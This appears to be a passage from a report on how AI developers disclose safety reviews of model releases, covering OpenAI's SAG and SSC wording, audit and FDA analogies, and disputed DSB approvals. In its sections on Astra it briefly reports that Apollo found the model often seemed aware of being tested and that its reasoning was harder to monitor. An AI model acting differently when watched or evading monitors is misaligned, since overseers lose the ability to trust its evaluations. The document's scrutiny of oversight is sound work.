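OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, was the first public statement that Astra might be Critical. In it, the company wrote that the evidence had "led us to conclude" this "last night". OpenAI was unusually exact about the time, but "us" could mean the SAG, the company's leadership or a team of researchers. Under the rules, rating models is the SAG's job, so it probably met on 6 August or had given its view by then, though OpenAI did not report this in the announcement.

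On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and that "we have delayed" parts of the model's development and release. A delay belongs at the top of the scale only if a review body asked for it, and OpenAI named no such body. OpenAI's own staff or executives may have chosen to wait.

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra and published its safety overview, a list of seven points. The list covered the model's hacking ability, its resistance to manipulation, its behaviour with users under 18 and the difficulty of monitoring its reasoning, but it didn't mention the SAG or the SSC. The system card opens with an almost identical list, so someone who reads only the opening of either document won't learn that an oversight body reviewed the release.

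OpenAI begins the Astra card's section on the Preparedness Framework by writing "we determined" that the model reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but not High in AI self-improvement. It mentions the review body, the SAG, after describing the capability tests, writing that its internal Safeguards Report "informed" the SAG's "recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient" for a public launch.

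This probably means that the SAG recommended treating the safeguards as sufficient and that leadership agreed, and most readers will take it that way. But grammatically, the words about sufficiency could apply only to leadership's determination, in which case the sentence would still be true if the SAG had recommended a more limited release. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI avoided this ambiguity by attributing the finding on safeguards directly to the SAG.

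The newer wording does make it clearer that leadership made the final judgement, as the framework provides. Readers of the 2025 wording could have thought that the SAG's finding had settled the matter. But OpenAI is now less clear about what its advisers thought.

OpenAI attributed one of the card's most debatable judgements, that it could deploy Astra despite less reliable monitoring, only to "us". It had found that reading Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, was a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour than with earlier models. But Astra did better than its predecessor in tests of whether it respects restrictions, and OpenAI wrote that these results "make us confident in still deploying" it. The company also promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over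 to unfamiliar situations.

This is a condition on future releases, but OpenAI didn't state the limit or name a body that would enforce it. The SAG may have considered the problem, since its recommendation covered safeguards that included monitoring. The card doesn't report the SAG's view on whether the loss was acceptable.

OpenAI did not mention the SSC anywhere in the card, even in the sections it added later in September. The committee may well have examined Astra, but neither the card nor the two September posts include even a claim that OpenAI briefed it.

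OpenAI mentions its Frontier Risk Council in the card but doesn't say that the council assessed Astra's release. The council gave feedback on biological attack scenarios that OpenAI is using to prepare for future models at the Critical level, which Astra hadn't reached in biology.

### Sol, Luna and dots

On 22 September, OpenAI added a section to the card for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It wrote that "we determined" both were below Critical in cybersecurity. A few sentences later, it wrote that the SAG "determined it had sufficient evidence to recommend" the same conclusion.

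This is an awkward way to report a recommendation. Taken literally, it means that the SAG found it had enough evidence to make one, and the reader has to assume that it did. The assumption is reasonable, because OpenAI adopted the conclusion and published results that support it. In Sandbox Bench, which tests whether a model can break through software that confines a program, Sol and Luna each succeeded on one of 22 targets, while Astra succeeded on ten. On a set of recently disclosed browser flaws, Sol built working attacks at most 5.5% of the time and Luna never did, compared with 31.5% for Astra. An outsider can partly check a finding like this without seeing the SAG's records, which isn't possible with a bare claim of review.

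OpenAI then repeated the sentence it had used for Astra, stating that the Safeguards Report had informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination. It used the sentence a third time on 29 September, for dots. The repetition may mean that each launch went through the same steps, or that someone copied the text and nobody looked at it closely. The claim can be tested, because if the sentence is true each time, OpenAI should have three SAG recommendations on file, including one specifically about dots.

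### Outside testers and the US government

OpenAI's cards also report the work of outside testers, whose conclusions can look like verdicts on a release. For the o3 card, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested early versions of the models over 15 days. According to OpenAI's summary, METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. It also warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances if they don't test a model until after training.

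Some of Astra's testers were even more careful. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, had three days to test the model. It reported that Astra often seemed aware of being tested, and it believed the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute said it had not directly tested whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

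These findings come from bodies with no stated role in the release decision. The UK government tested Astra and the SAG made a recommendation on its safeguards, but only the recommendation was a step towards a release. OpenAI described the testers' limits in some detail but gave the SAG's work half a sentence.

The clearest claim that an outside body changed a release is in the card for the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch and that, "at their request", it was starting with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had also told the government who was taking part.

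That is a fairly strong claim of a condition. OpenAI named the party that asked for the change and described the change. The government could also contradict OpenAI in public, which an employee on the SAG would find much harder. But OpenAI didn't say which agency made the request or whether the company felt free to refuse. Proving the claim would require seeing the request itself and an earlier plan for a wider launch.

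### Whether OpenAI names its reviewers less often

The table lists OpenAI's wording by date. Where OpenAI worded a judgement differently in different parts of a card, each part has its own row.

| Model and place | Date | Body named | Words used | Outcome stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 preview, company post | September 2024 | SSC | "reviewed" | None |
| o3 and o4-mini, introduction | April 2025 | SAG | "reviewed", "determined" | Below High in all categories |
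| ChatGPT agent, introduction | July 2025 | None | "have decided" | High in biology and chemistry |
| ChatGPT agent, safeguards section | July 2025 | SAG | "recommendation", "finding" | High in biology and chemistry; safeguards sufficient |
| GPT-5, introduction | August 2025 | None | "have decided" | High in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, introduction | May 2026 | None | "are treating" | High in cybersecurity, and in biology and chemistry |
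| GPT-5.6 models, introduction | July 2026 | None | "are treating" | Same, but below High in self-improvement |
| Astra, post before launch | September 2026 | None | "believe" | Critical in cybersecurity; safeguards sufficient |
| Astra, capability rating in card | September 2026 | None | "determined" | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry |
| Astra, safeguards section | September 2026 | SAG and leadership | "recommendation", "determination" | Safeguards sufficient for launch |
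| Sol and Luna, cybersecurity section | September 2026 | SAG | "determined", "recommend" | Below Critical |
| Sol, Luna and dots, safeguards sections | September 2026 | SAG and leadership | "recommendation", "determination" | Safeguards sufficient for launch |

OpenAI has stopped naming the SAG in the introductions to its cards. It named the SAG there for o3 and o4-mini, but not for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5, in the 2026 introductions, or in the overview of Astra. There is no clear decline further inside the cards. OpenAI named the SAG in the safeguards section for ChatGPT agent and again for all three of its September 2026 launches.

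House style explains much of the change. Companies write "we" about nearly everything they do, and the passage on Sol and Luna shows that OpenAI can write "we determined" about a question on which it also consulted the SAG. So "we" is not evidence that the company skipped a review. House style doesn't explain why OpenAI named the SAG so prominently in the o3 card. That may be because the card was the first under a new version of the framework, which gave OpenAI a reason to show readers the new process in use.

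There are too few cases, and they are too mixed, to support a charge that OpenAI names the SAG selectively to reassure people. Some cases fit that charge: OpenAI credited the SAG with finding that o3 was below High and that Sol and Luna were below Critical, but used only "we" when it rated Astra Critical. Others don't. OpenAI credited the SAG with recommending the High rating for ChatGPT agent, and it named nobody when it reported the reassuring finding that Astra fell below High in self-improvement.

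OpenAI could also argue that launch posts needn't repeat the SAG's role because its Preparedness Framework already describes it, but this is the weakest of the explanations. Leadership can overrule or bypass the SAG and needn't wait for the SSC, so readers can't infer from the rules that either body supported a particular release, or even took part. For that they need a statement about that model, which OpenAI can make in a single sentence, as the safeguards sections show.

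## What review statements leave out

Readers of OpenAI's fullest review statements can learn that the SAG took part in a release and roughly what it recommended, but not when it met, what it read or whether anyone disagreed. US auditors and drug advisers also review things outsiders can't inspect, often with a lot of money at stake, and they work under written rules on what to publish.

### How auditors and drug advisers report

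An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors who can't see the books. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and its standard *AS 3101* sets out what a favourable report must contain. The auditor must name the company, list every financial statement it examined with the dates covered, and identify the accounting rules it applied. It must also give an opinion on whether the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances.

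A second part explains the basis for that opinion. The auditor describes in general terms what it tested and states that it is independent of the company. It also signs and dates the report and gives the year it began auditing the company, so investors can see how long the relationship has lasted.

In most cases auditors must also describe "critical audit matters". These are points that they raised, or had to raise, with the client's audit committee, that concern significant figures in the accounts, and that called for especially difficult judgement. They explain why each one was difficult and how they dealt with it. Auditors who find none must say so, though the PCAOB expects most audits to produce at least one.

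Audit reports all follow the same format, so investors can spot a departure from it. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence, or who thinks the accounts break the rules, can't leave out the opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires even a qualified report, in which the auditor accepts the accounts with a stated exception, to contain the same basic parts as a clean one. AI developers have no standard format for review statements, so a missing verdict could mean that the reviewers objected or only that someone wrote the statement in a hurry.

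The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on some drug decisions. The committees advise and the agency decides, so they are more like the SAG than auditors are. Under the rules for prescription drugs, the committee hears all the relevant information in open session, except what the law protects from disclosure. The agency publishes briefing papers before the meeting, members usually vote on specific questions, and the public can get the minutes and transcripts afterwards. The FDA's *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents* also cover publishing members' financial interests and the waivers that let members with a conflict of interest take part.

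Both systems have weaknesses. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* reported that the average number of critical audit matters keeps falling at firms of all sizes, and that the board was researching why. In *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*, the consumer group Public Citizen complained that briefing papers typically come out only two full business days before a meeting, and asked for five to seven. It also wanted the FDA to stop granting nearly all conflict-of-interest waivers. But the critics could identify these problems because the reports, dates and waivers were public.

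AI reviewers can't copy an audit report exactly. An auditor is an outside firm that judges past figures against detailed rules, while SAG members are staff who predict the harm a new model might do and judge it against a loose standard. These differences are a reason for reviewers to publish more about how they reached their view.

### A checklist, applied to the o1 statement

The two sets of rules suggest ten things a review statement should cover. The table compares these ten things with what OpenAI wrote about o1 in September 2024.

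| Field | Nearest equivalent in an audit or drug review | What OpenAI disclosed about o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of review | Date of the auditor's report or committee meeting | Nothing |
| Model version | Each financial statement, with its period | "OpenAI o1", with no version |
| Documents supplied | Briefing papers | Launch criteria and safety test results, in general terms |
| Time allowed | Date the briefing papers came out | Nothing |
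| Who was present | Minutes and transcript | Name of the committee, but no attendance |
| Conflicts of interest | Declaration of independence; financial interests and waivers | Nothing |
| Finding | Auditor's opinion; committee's vote | Nothing |
| Dissent | Split vote | Nothing |
| Conditions | Advice to restrict a drug's use or study it further | Nothing |
| Follow-up | Notice that the company has corrected earlier accounts | A promise of regular reports to the committee |

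OpenAI gave partial information on four of the ten fields and none on the other six.

The date of a review matters because only a review before launch can change the release. OpenAI released the o1 preview on 12 September and published the statement four days later. The statement's wording fits whether the committee examined the results in August or the day after the launch.

The version matters because developers keep changing models. OpenAI wrote that the committee had reviewed "OpenAI o1", but elsewhere in the same post it referred to the system card for "o1-preview". It released the full o1 that December. If the committee saw results only for the preview, its review didn't cover the December model, but a customer who read the post when the full model launched could easily have thought it did.

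OpenAI disclosed that the committee saw both the criteria and the results, so its members could at least compare the two. But "results" could mean every test report or a two-page summary by the people who wanted to launch. Publishing the documents' titles and page counts would settle this without revealing their contents.

OpenAI publishes how long some outside testers had with a model, such as Apollo's three days with Astra, but not how long its own reviewers had to review the evidence. Directors who get a long report the night before a decision will probably have to rely on the presentation that comes with it.

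An attendance record would show whether a quorum attended and whether executives stayed in the room while the members deliberated. For o1, it would also show whether Altman took part, since he still belonged to the committee that probably reviewed the model.

OpenAI didn't disclose any conflicts of interest. It identified D'Angelo as the chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website, but didn't say whether Quora did business with OpenAI. Such a link needn't disqualify a director, and the FDA sometimes lets experts with conflicts take part, but readers could consider it if they knew about it.

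The most serious omission is what the committee concluded. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that a planned safety framework would be "approved by" the SSC, so it used the stronger verb when it meant approval. The committee probably couldn't approve a launch when it reviewed o1, but OpenAI could still have reported what the members thought, as it did for the SAG in the *o3 and o4-mini system card* seven months later.

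Outsiders need to know about dissent because a unanimous recommendation is better evidence than one in which the only biologist disagreed. They also need to know what conditions the reviewers set. If reviewers accept a model only for a small group of customers, for example, outsiders who know this can notice when the company opens it to everyone.

OpenAI did better on follow-up. It promised that the committee would receive regular reports on current and future models, including on monitoring after release, but it didn't promise to tell the public if those reports changed the committee's view of o1.

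A statement that covers all ten fields could still be short and give little help to an attacker or a competitor. For an imaginary model, it might read: "Six of the seven SAG members, all employees with shares in the company, met on 4 June to consider the release candidate of 25 May. They had received the full Capabilities and Safeguards Reports six days earlier. Five recommended release to verified customers only, and one wanted more tests of the monitoring first. The group will look at misuse data in September before advising on wider access."

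### Releases with a late safety document or none

Developers sometimes release a model without publishing any safety document. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that Google's head of product for Gemini explained this on 3 April by calling the release "experimental". Google had promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and its critics read that promise as covering experimental models that anyone could use.

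Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called it "meager". Bankston thought Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until all its users had the model. If the tests were unfinished, no internal review body could have seen the full results before the public got access. Google denied breaking its commitments and said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". A longer report appeared in late June.

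In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks" during development, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But TIME reported that the institute received the model only after its release. Google's reply may be literally true, since it kept developing the model after releasing the preview. Most readers, though, would think the institute had checked the model before the public could use it. Google would have prevented that misunderstanding by stating when the institute received the model.

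OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. This argument has some merit. The SAG found that those stronger models were below High, so GPT-4.1 probably was too. But a less capable model can still have weaker safeguards, and OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* cited a gain of 21.4 points on a software engineering test.

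The classification also affects who reviews the model. OpenAI's framework covers frontier models, so classifying GPT-4.1 as non-frontier could have exempted it from SAG review. The SAG settles doubtful cases, but OpenAI didn't disclose whether anyone had asked the SAG about GPT-4.1.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking together on 5 March 2026, but its system card covered only Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, found no public safety results for Pro and no explanation for their absence. They had noticed the gap after testing an earlier Pro model on biology tasks, on which it did much better than they expected. They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters would still apply.

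After readers commented, Mahajan and the co-author added that Pro is probably the same model using more computing power for each answer. OpenAI had given that reason for not repeating most tests on the Pro version of GPT-5, which it expected to score close to the ordinary version. It did rerun the biology tests, because the ordinary version was already near the High threshold. So OpenAI had a sensible rule and had explained it once. When o3-pro came out without a card, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had said that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected little difference, "they should just say that".

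Chinese developers publish much less. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of 857 models released by nine leading companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine models had results available at or before launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. The count also includes years when few developers anywhere published safety results, so the percentage is weaker evidence about current practice than it seems.

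### Models that only staff use

Staff may use a model for months before its release review. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly scorecard, reports that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI said the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". It deserves credit for answering, but this means the outside findings came too late to affect how its staff first used the model.

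Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed that developers report what an internal model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply, and who governs it. Developers could put some of this in system cards and send the rest to regulators in private. The checklist would also work for internal models if the date staff first got access replaced the launch date. Without that date, a company could truthfully report a review "before release" of a model that had already been writing its code for months.

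### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in the two areas closest to release reviews.

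| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The governance grade is less relevant than its name suggests, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. A company could get a B without ever publishing a finding by a review body.

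The experts objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and that xAI hasn't defined who decides. They also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives.

The institute isn't a neutral judge, since one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be controlled. It also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume official reports are truthful, so its grades can't show whether a claimed review took place.

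*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, a significant fall from the previous year, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Part of the fall may come from changes in method, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported that xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14 and disclosed nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce them.

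The total covers subjects ranging from training data to environmental impact, so it isn't a grade for disclosure about governance. But the scoring method would suit review statements. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scored zero for explaining how it acquires training data, even though it had said that the data came from public sources, partners and users. By that standard, a sentence saying that a committee reviewed o1 would probably also score zero.

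Wan and colleagues also disclosed their own conflict of interest. Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies in the index, in October 2025. They write that they had finished the scores before then, that Klyman did no further work on the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. The disclosure took three sentences, and a developer could write a similar one for a reviewer with a similar conflict.

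### The reasons for saying less

Developers seldom explain why they leave out the date or result of a review. OpenAI reserves the right to redact test results and safeguards, for example to protect safety or its intellectual property. Companies may also worry that disclosure would lose them legal privilege and make their reviewers less frank.

The security argument is right about some documents. A Safeguards Report that lists the attacks a monitor misses would be useful to attackers. Trade secrets raise a similar problem, and the FDA can close the part of a committee meeting in which a company presents confidential information. FDA rules limit who may attend that part, mainly to committee members, consultants and agency staff. The agency also protects the secrecy of drug trials that haven't been made public. A developer has the same interest in hiding an unreleased model, but that interest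 mostly ends at launch, when the review statement would come out anyway.

Auditors also handle their clients' confidential information. The PCAOB doesn't expect them to reveal unpublished information about a company unless they need it to explain a critical audit matter. An AI developer could apply a similar rule to its reviewers' reasons and still publish the date, the finding and the conditions in full.

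Legal privilege is a narrower obstacle. In the United States it protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company can withhold its lawyers' memo to the SSC and still disclose that the committee met on a given day and asked for a delay. Lawsuits may be a greater worry. The Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death claims against AI companies have multiplied, and a published objection from a committee member would help a plaintiff. Lawyers may have good reason to advise silence, so outsiders shouldn't take silence as a sign that nobody objected.

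The hardest argument to answer is about candour. SAG members already depend on leadership for their seats, and they might object less often if their objections became public. The FDA accepts this argument for closed sessions. Its rules let committee members discuss a meeting afterwards, but not attribute individual views from a closed session or reveal how many people voted each way. The SSC and the SAG meet only in private, so FDA practice doesn't support demanding their vote counts. In a committee as small as the SSC, a vote count might also let readers guess who dissented, even without names.

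Developers could still publish the finding and the main argument against it without attributing either to anyone. They could also publish a fuller account a few months after launch, when the decision is no longer under pressure but people are still using the model. FDA rules similarly let the agency keep a committee's advice confidential while it considers what to do, and release many of the related records once it has acted.

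Some details are too sensitive to publish even then, and a developer could give those to a regulator in confidence. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition whose members include civil society, academic and media organisations as well as companies, argues in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that private disclosure can't create the trust and accountability that public transparency does. An official who held the review's minutes could recognise a false claim of approval, but the public would benefit only if that official were free to contradict the developer.

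## Cases in which a claimed approval was checked

On at least three occasions, people with inside access checked an account of a release review against what had happened and found that the two didn't match. All three involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the panel that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. They date from 2022 and 2023, before OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately OpenAI describes its reviews today. In two of them, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, privately gave an assurance to directors or a colleague. Only the Bing test in India led to a false public statement, which Microsoft made.

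The cases became public because OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He was back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Reporters then tried to find out what the directors had meant. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal published an account in March 2025, drawn from a forthcoming book, and Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker in April 2026. A month later, several of the people involved testified under oath at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

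These cases show who was in a position to notice when a review was described wrongly, and that the public heard about it only much later. They can't show how often Altman or anyone else misdescribed a review, because a director who asks for the paperwork and finds it in order has no reason to tell a reporter.

### The GPT-4 features

In the winter of 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the DSB had approved only one. This account comes from the journalist Keach Hagey, as summarised by the education company DeepLearning.AI in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

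Farrow and Marantz described the episode slightly differently. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), which drew on Farrow's posts about the investigation, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

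The two accounts are consistent if the features that lacked approval were also the most contentious. Hagey's shows more clearly how far off the assurance was, since two of the three approvals did not exist. The New Yorker's explains that Toner found out by asking for records instead of relying on anyone's memory. The accounts corroborate each other less than they seem to, though, because Toner is central to both and the reporters may have talked to the same people.

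Altman could have been wrong without lying. He might have misunderstood a subordinate or mistaken a favourable discussion for an approval. The directors would still have been misinformed and would have had no reason to ask about the panel's objections.

If Altman had said only that the DSB had "looked at" the features, Toner might have found nothing in the records to contradict him.

Microsoft's 2023 statement that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 could be accurate even if Altman's was not, so the public could not have spotted the problem from it. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, so the DSB had time to consider the features after Altman vouched for them. The DSB could also have reviewed the model without approving every feature built on it.

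Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events in the New Yorker investigation, as IBTimes UK noted. In May 2026 he told a jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026). That testimony is about his intentions and doesn't settle whether the approvals existed.

In a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported, Toner said one reason the board had taken so long to act was that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for whatever worried the directors. Such explanations are hard to reject when a director has only a conversation to go on. Once Toner had the panel's paperwork, she could compare his account with something he hadn't supplied.

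### The Bing test in India

Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that it and OpenAI reviewed models through the Deployment Safety Board before their first release. But in 2022 Microsoft had run a test in India without the board's approval.

In June 2024, the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4 (Roose, 2024). Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft had not first obtained approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

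Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him. He had been willing to give up about $1.7 million in OpenAI equity rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his information was right.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied the story but confirmed its main points after the newspaper published it. Microsoft had also talked about its Indian tests more than a year earlier, when Semafor asked about users' complaints about Sydney, the code name for Bing's chatbot. The table lists these statements alongside the claim in Microsoft's paper for the British government.

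| Date | Microsoft's statement | How it compares with the final version |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | It began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020 | May be true, but leaves out the later test with an early GPT-4 |
| 2023, paper for the British government | The DSB reviews models before first release and had reviewed GPT-4 | GPT-4 did get a review, but at least one test on users came first |
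| June 2024, before publication | The India tests used no OpenAI models; a predecessor of the DSB reviewed and approved the GPT-4 technology released in early 2023 | The first part was wrong; Microsoft did not withdraw the second |
| June 2024, after publication | Bing ran a "small flight" mixing in results from an early version of what became GPT-4; the DSB had not reviewed it beforehand but approved it later | This is the final version |

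Microsoft uses "flight" to mean a trial on a limited share of real users. Shaw began the correction with "After more research", so he had probably issued a flat denial before anyone at Microsoft had checked thoroughly. An honest mistake seems more likely than a lie, because many people at both companies could have exposed a lie, but either way the denial misled readers who didn't see the correction.

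Many readers saw only the denial. The NZ Herald ran a syndicated copy of the first version of Roose's article, which has Shaw's denial without the correction. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, treated the India story as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and noted that Microsoft denied it. That was a fair summary at the time, but relying on the denial of the company he was accusing made Kokotajlo look like a weak witness when his account was accurate.

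In his first statement, Shaw also credited the approval of GPT-4 to a "predecessor" of the DSB, whereas Microsoft had credited the DSB itself in its paper. Both can be true if the companies later renamed the body, but someone looking for the minutes of that approval would need to know which body to ask about.

*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes The New Yorker's account of how Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of "the breach" in India. An employee pulled her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about it. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

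On this account, Altman left out that Microsoft had gone ahead with the deployment without the panel's approval, but he didn't claim that the panel had approved it. The directors would reasonably have assumed that the review process was working. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the trial, listed the deployment among the red flags that led the board to fire him.

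Microsoft's defence is that the test was small and that the panel approved it afterwards. The later approval is some evidence that the reviewers found the test tolerable, but the test had already happened, and refusing would have meant accusing one of the two companies that ran the panel. Mowshowitz also doubted that the test's size settled the matter. He argued in *OpenAI #12* (thezvi) that its results had entered the training data and so could plausibly affect later models permanently. That is hard to establish, but Microsoft's admission that the panel hadn't reviewed the test beforehand doesn't depend on it.

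OpenAI could say in its own defence that Microsoft ran the test. That wouldn't explain why Altman didn't tell the board.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the general counsel

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman told her the legal department had determined that a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). If Murati had believed him, she would have had no reason to wait for the panel's approval, even though he wasn't claiming that the panel had given it.

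Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. She testified that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the panel.

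Hagey's earlier account has the same outline, but according to thezvi, it reports that Kwon, the head lawyer, said he had not told Altman any such thing. Murati swore only that the two men's accounts conflicted and that she believed Altman's was untrue. Kwon might have given a narrower opinion that Altman stretched, for instance that a modest update didn't automatically require a review. Murati's testimony doesn't rule that out, though she plainly didn't see it that way.

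Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included the episode in the 52-page memo about Altman that he sent to the independent directors in 2023. The section is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The memo does not seem to be independent evidence. In his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon about the episode. He also said that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and that he realised in hindsight he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed sending it there.

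Sutskever conceded these points under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer. The memo was an important part of the case against Altman, but on this question it relied on Murati's account and screenshots alone. Sutskever said he had fully believed what she told him, and that second-hand knowledge can be useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". He had given the directors a serious accusation about a safety review without establishing whether the review took place.

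Musk's side made a similar mistake in court. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's testimony contradicts the first claim and supports the second. Molo put both claims to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's team was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo's claims were true, so his opinion is not evidence that Altman released the model without a review.

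Murati may have something to gain from damaging OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because she left the company in 2024 and founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. But she called her criticism "completely management related" and did not present herself as exposing a safety scandal. She had also wanted Altman back after the board fired him, and she testified that the board's process for firing him could not be trusted. She probably would not have volunteered that if she were set on destroying him.

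Murati's account also fits a wider concern she described in court, about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). A false report of someone else's opinion works only until the listener checks with that person. Murati could ask Kwon because they were colleagues, but an outsider who had heard the same assurance could not have.

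thezvi, though very critical of Altman, thought that skipping the panel for GPT-4 Turbo would not have been crazy. The model was a new version of one that the panel had already reviewed, and a company can't reasonably send every update through a full review. The objection is to how Altman reportedly reached that position. An executive who thinks a review unnecessary can argue for that openly, and the reviewers can answer. By citing a lawyer's ruling, he made the question look closed.

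The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would handle that question today, so a colleague told that an update was exempt would know which body should have exempted it.

### Altman's defence and the WilmerHale review

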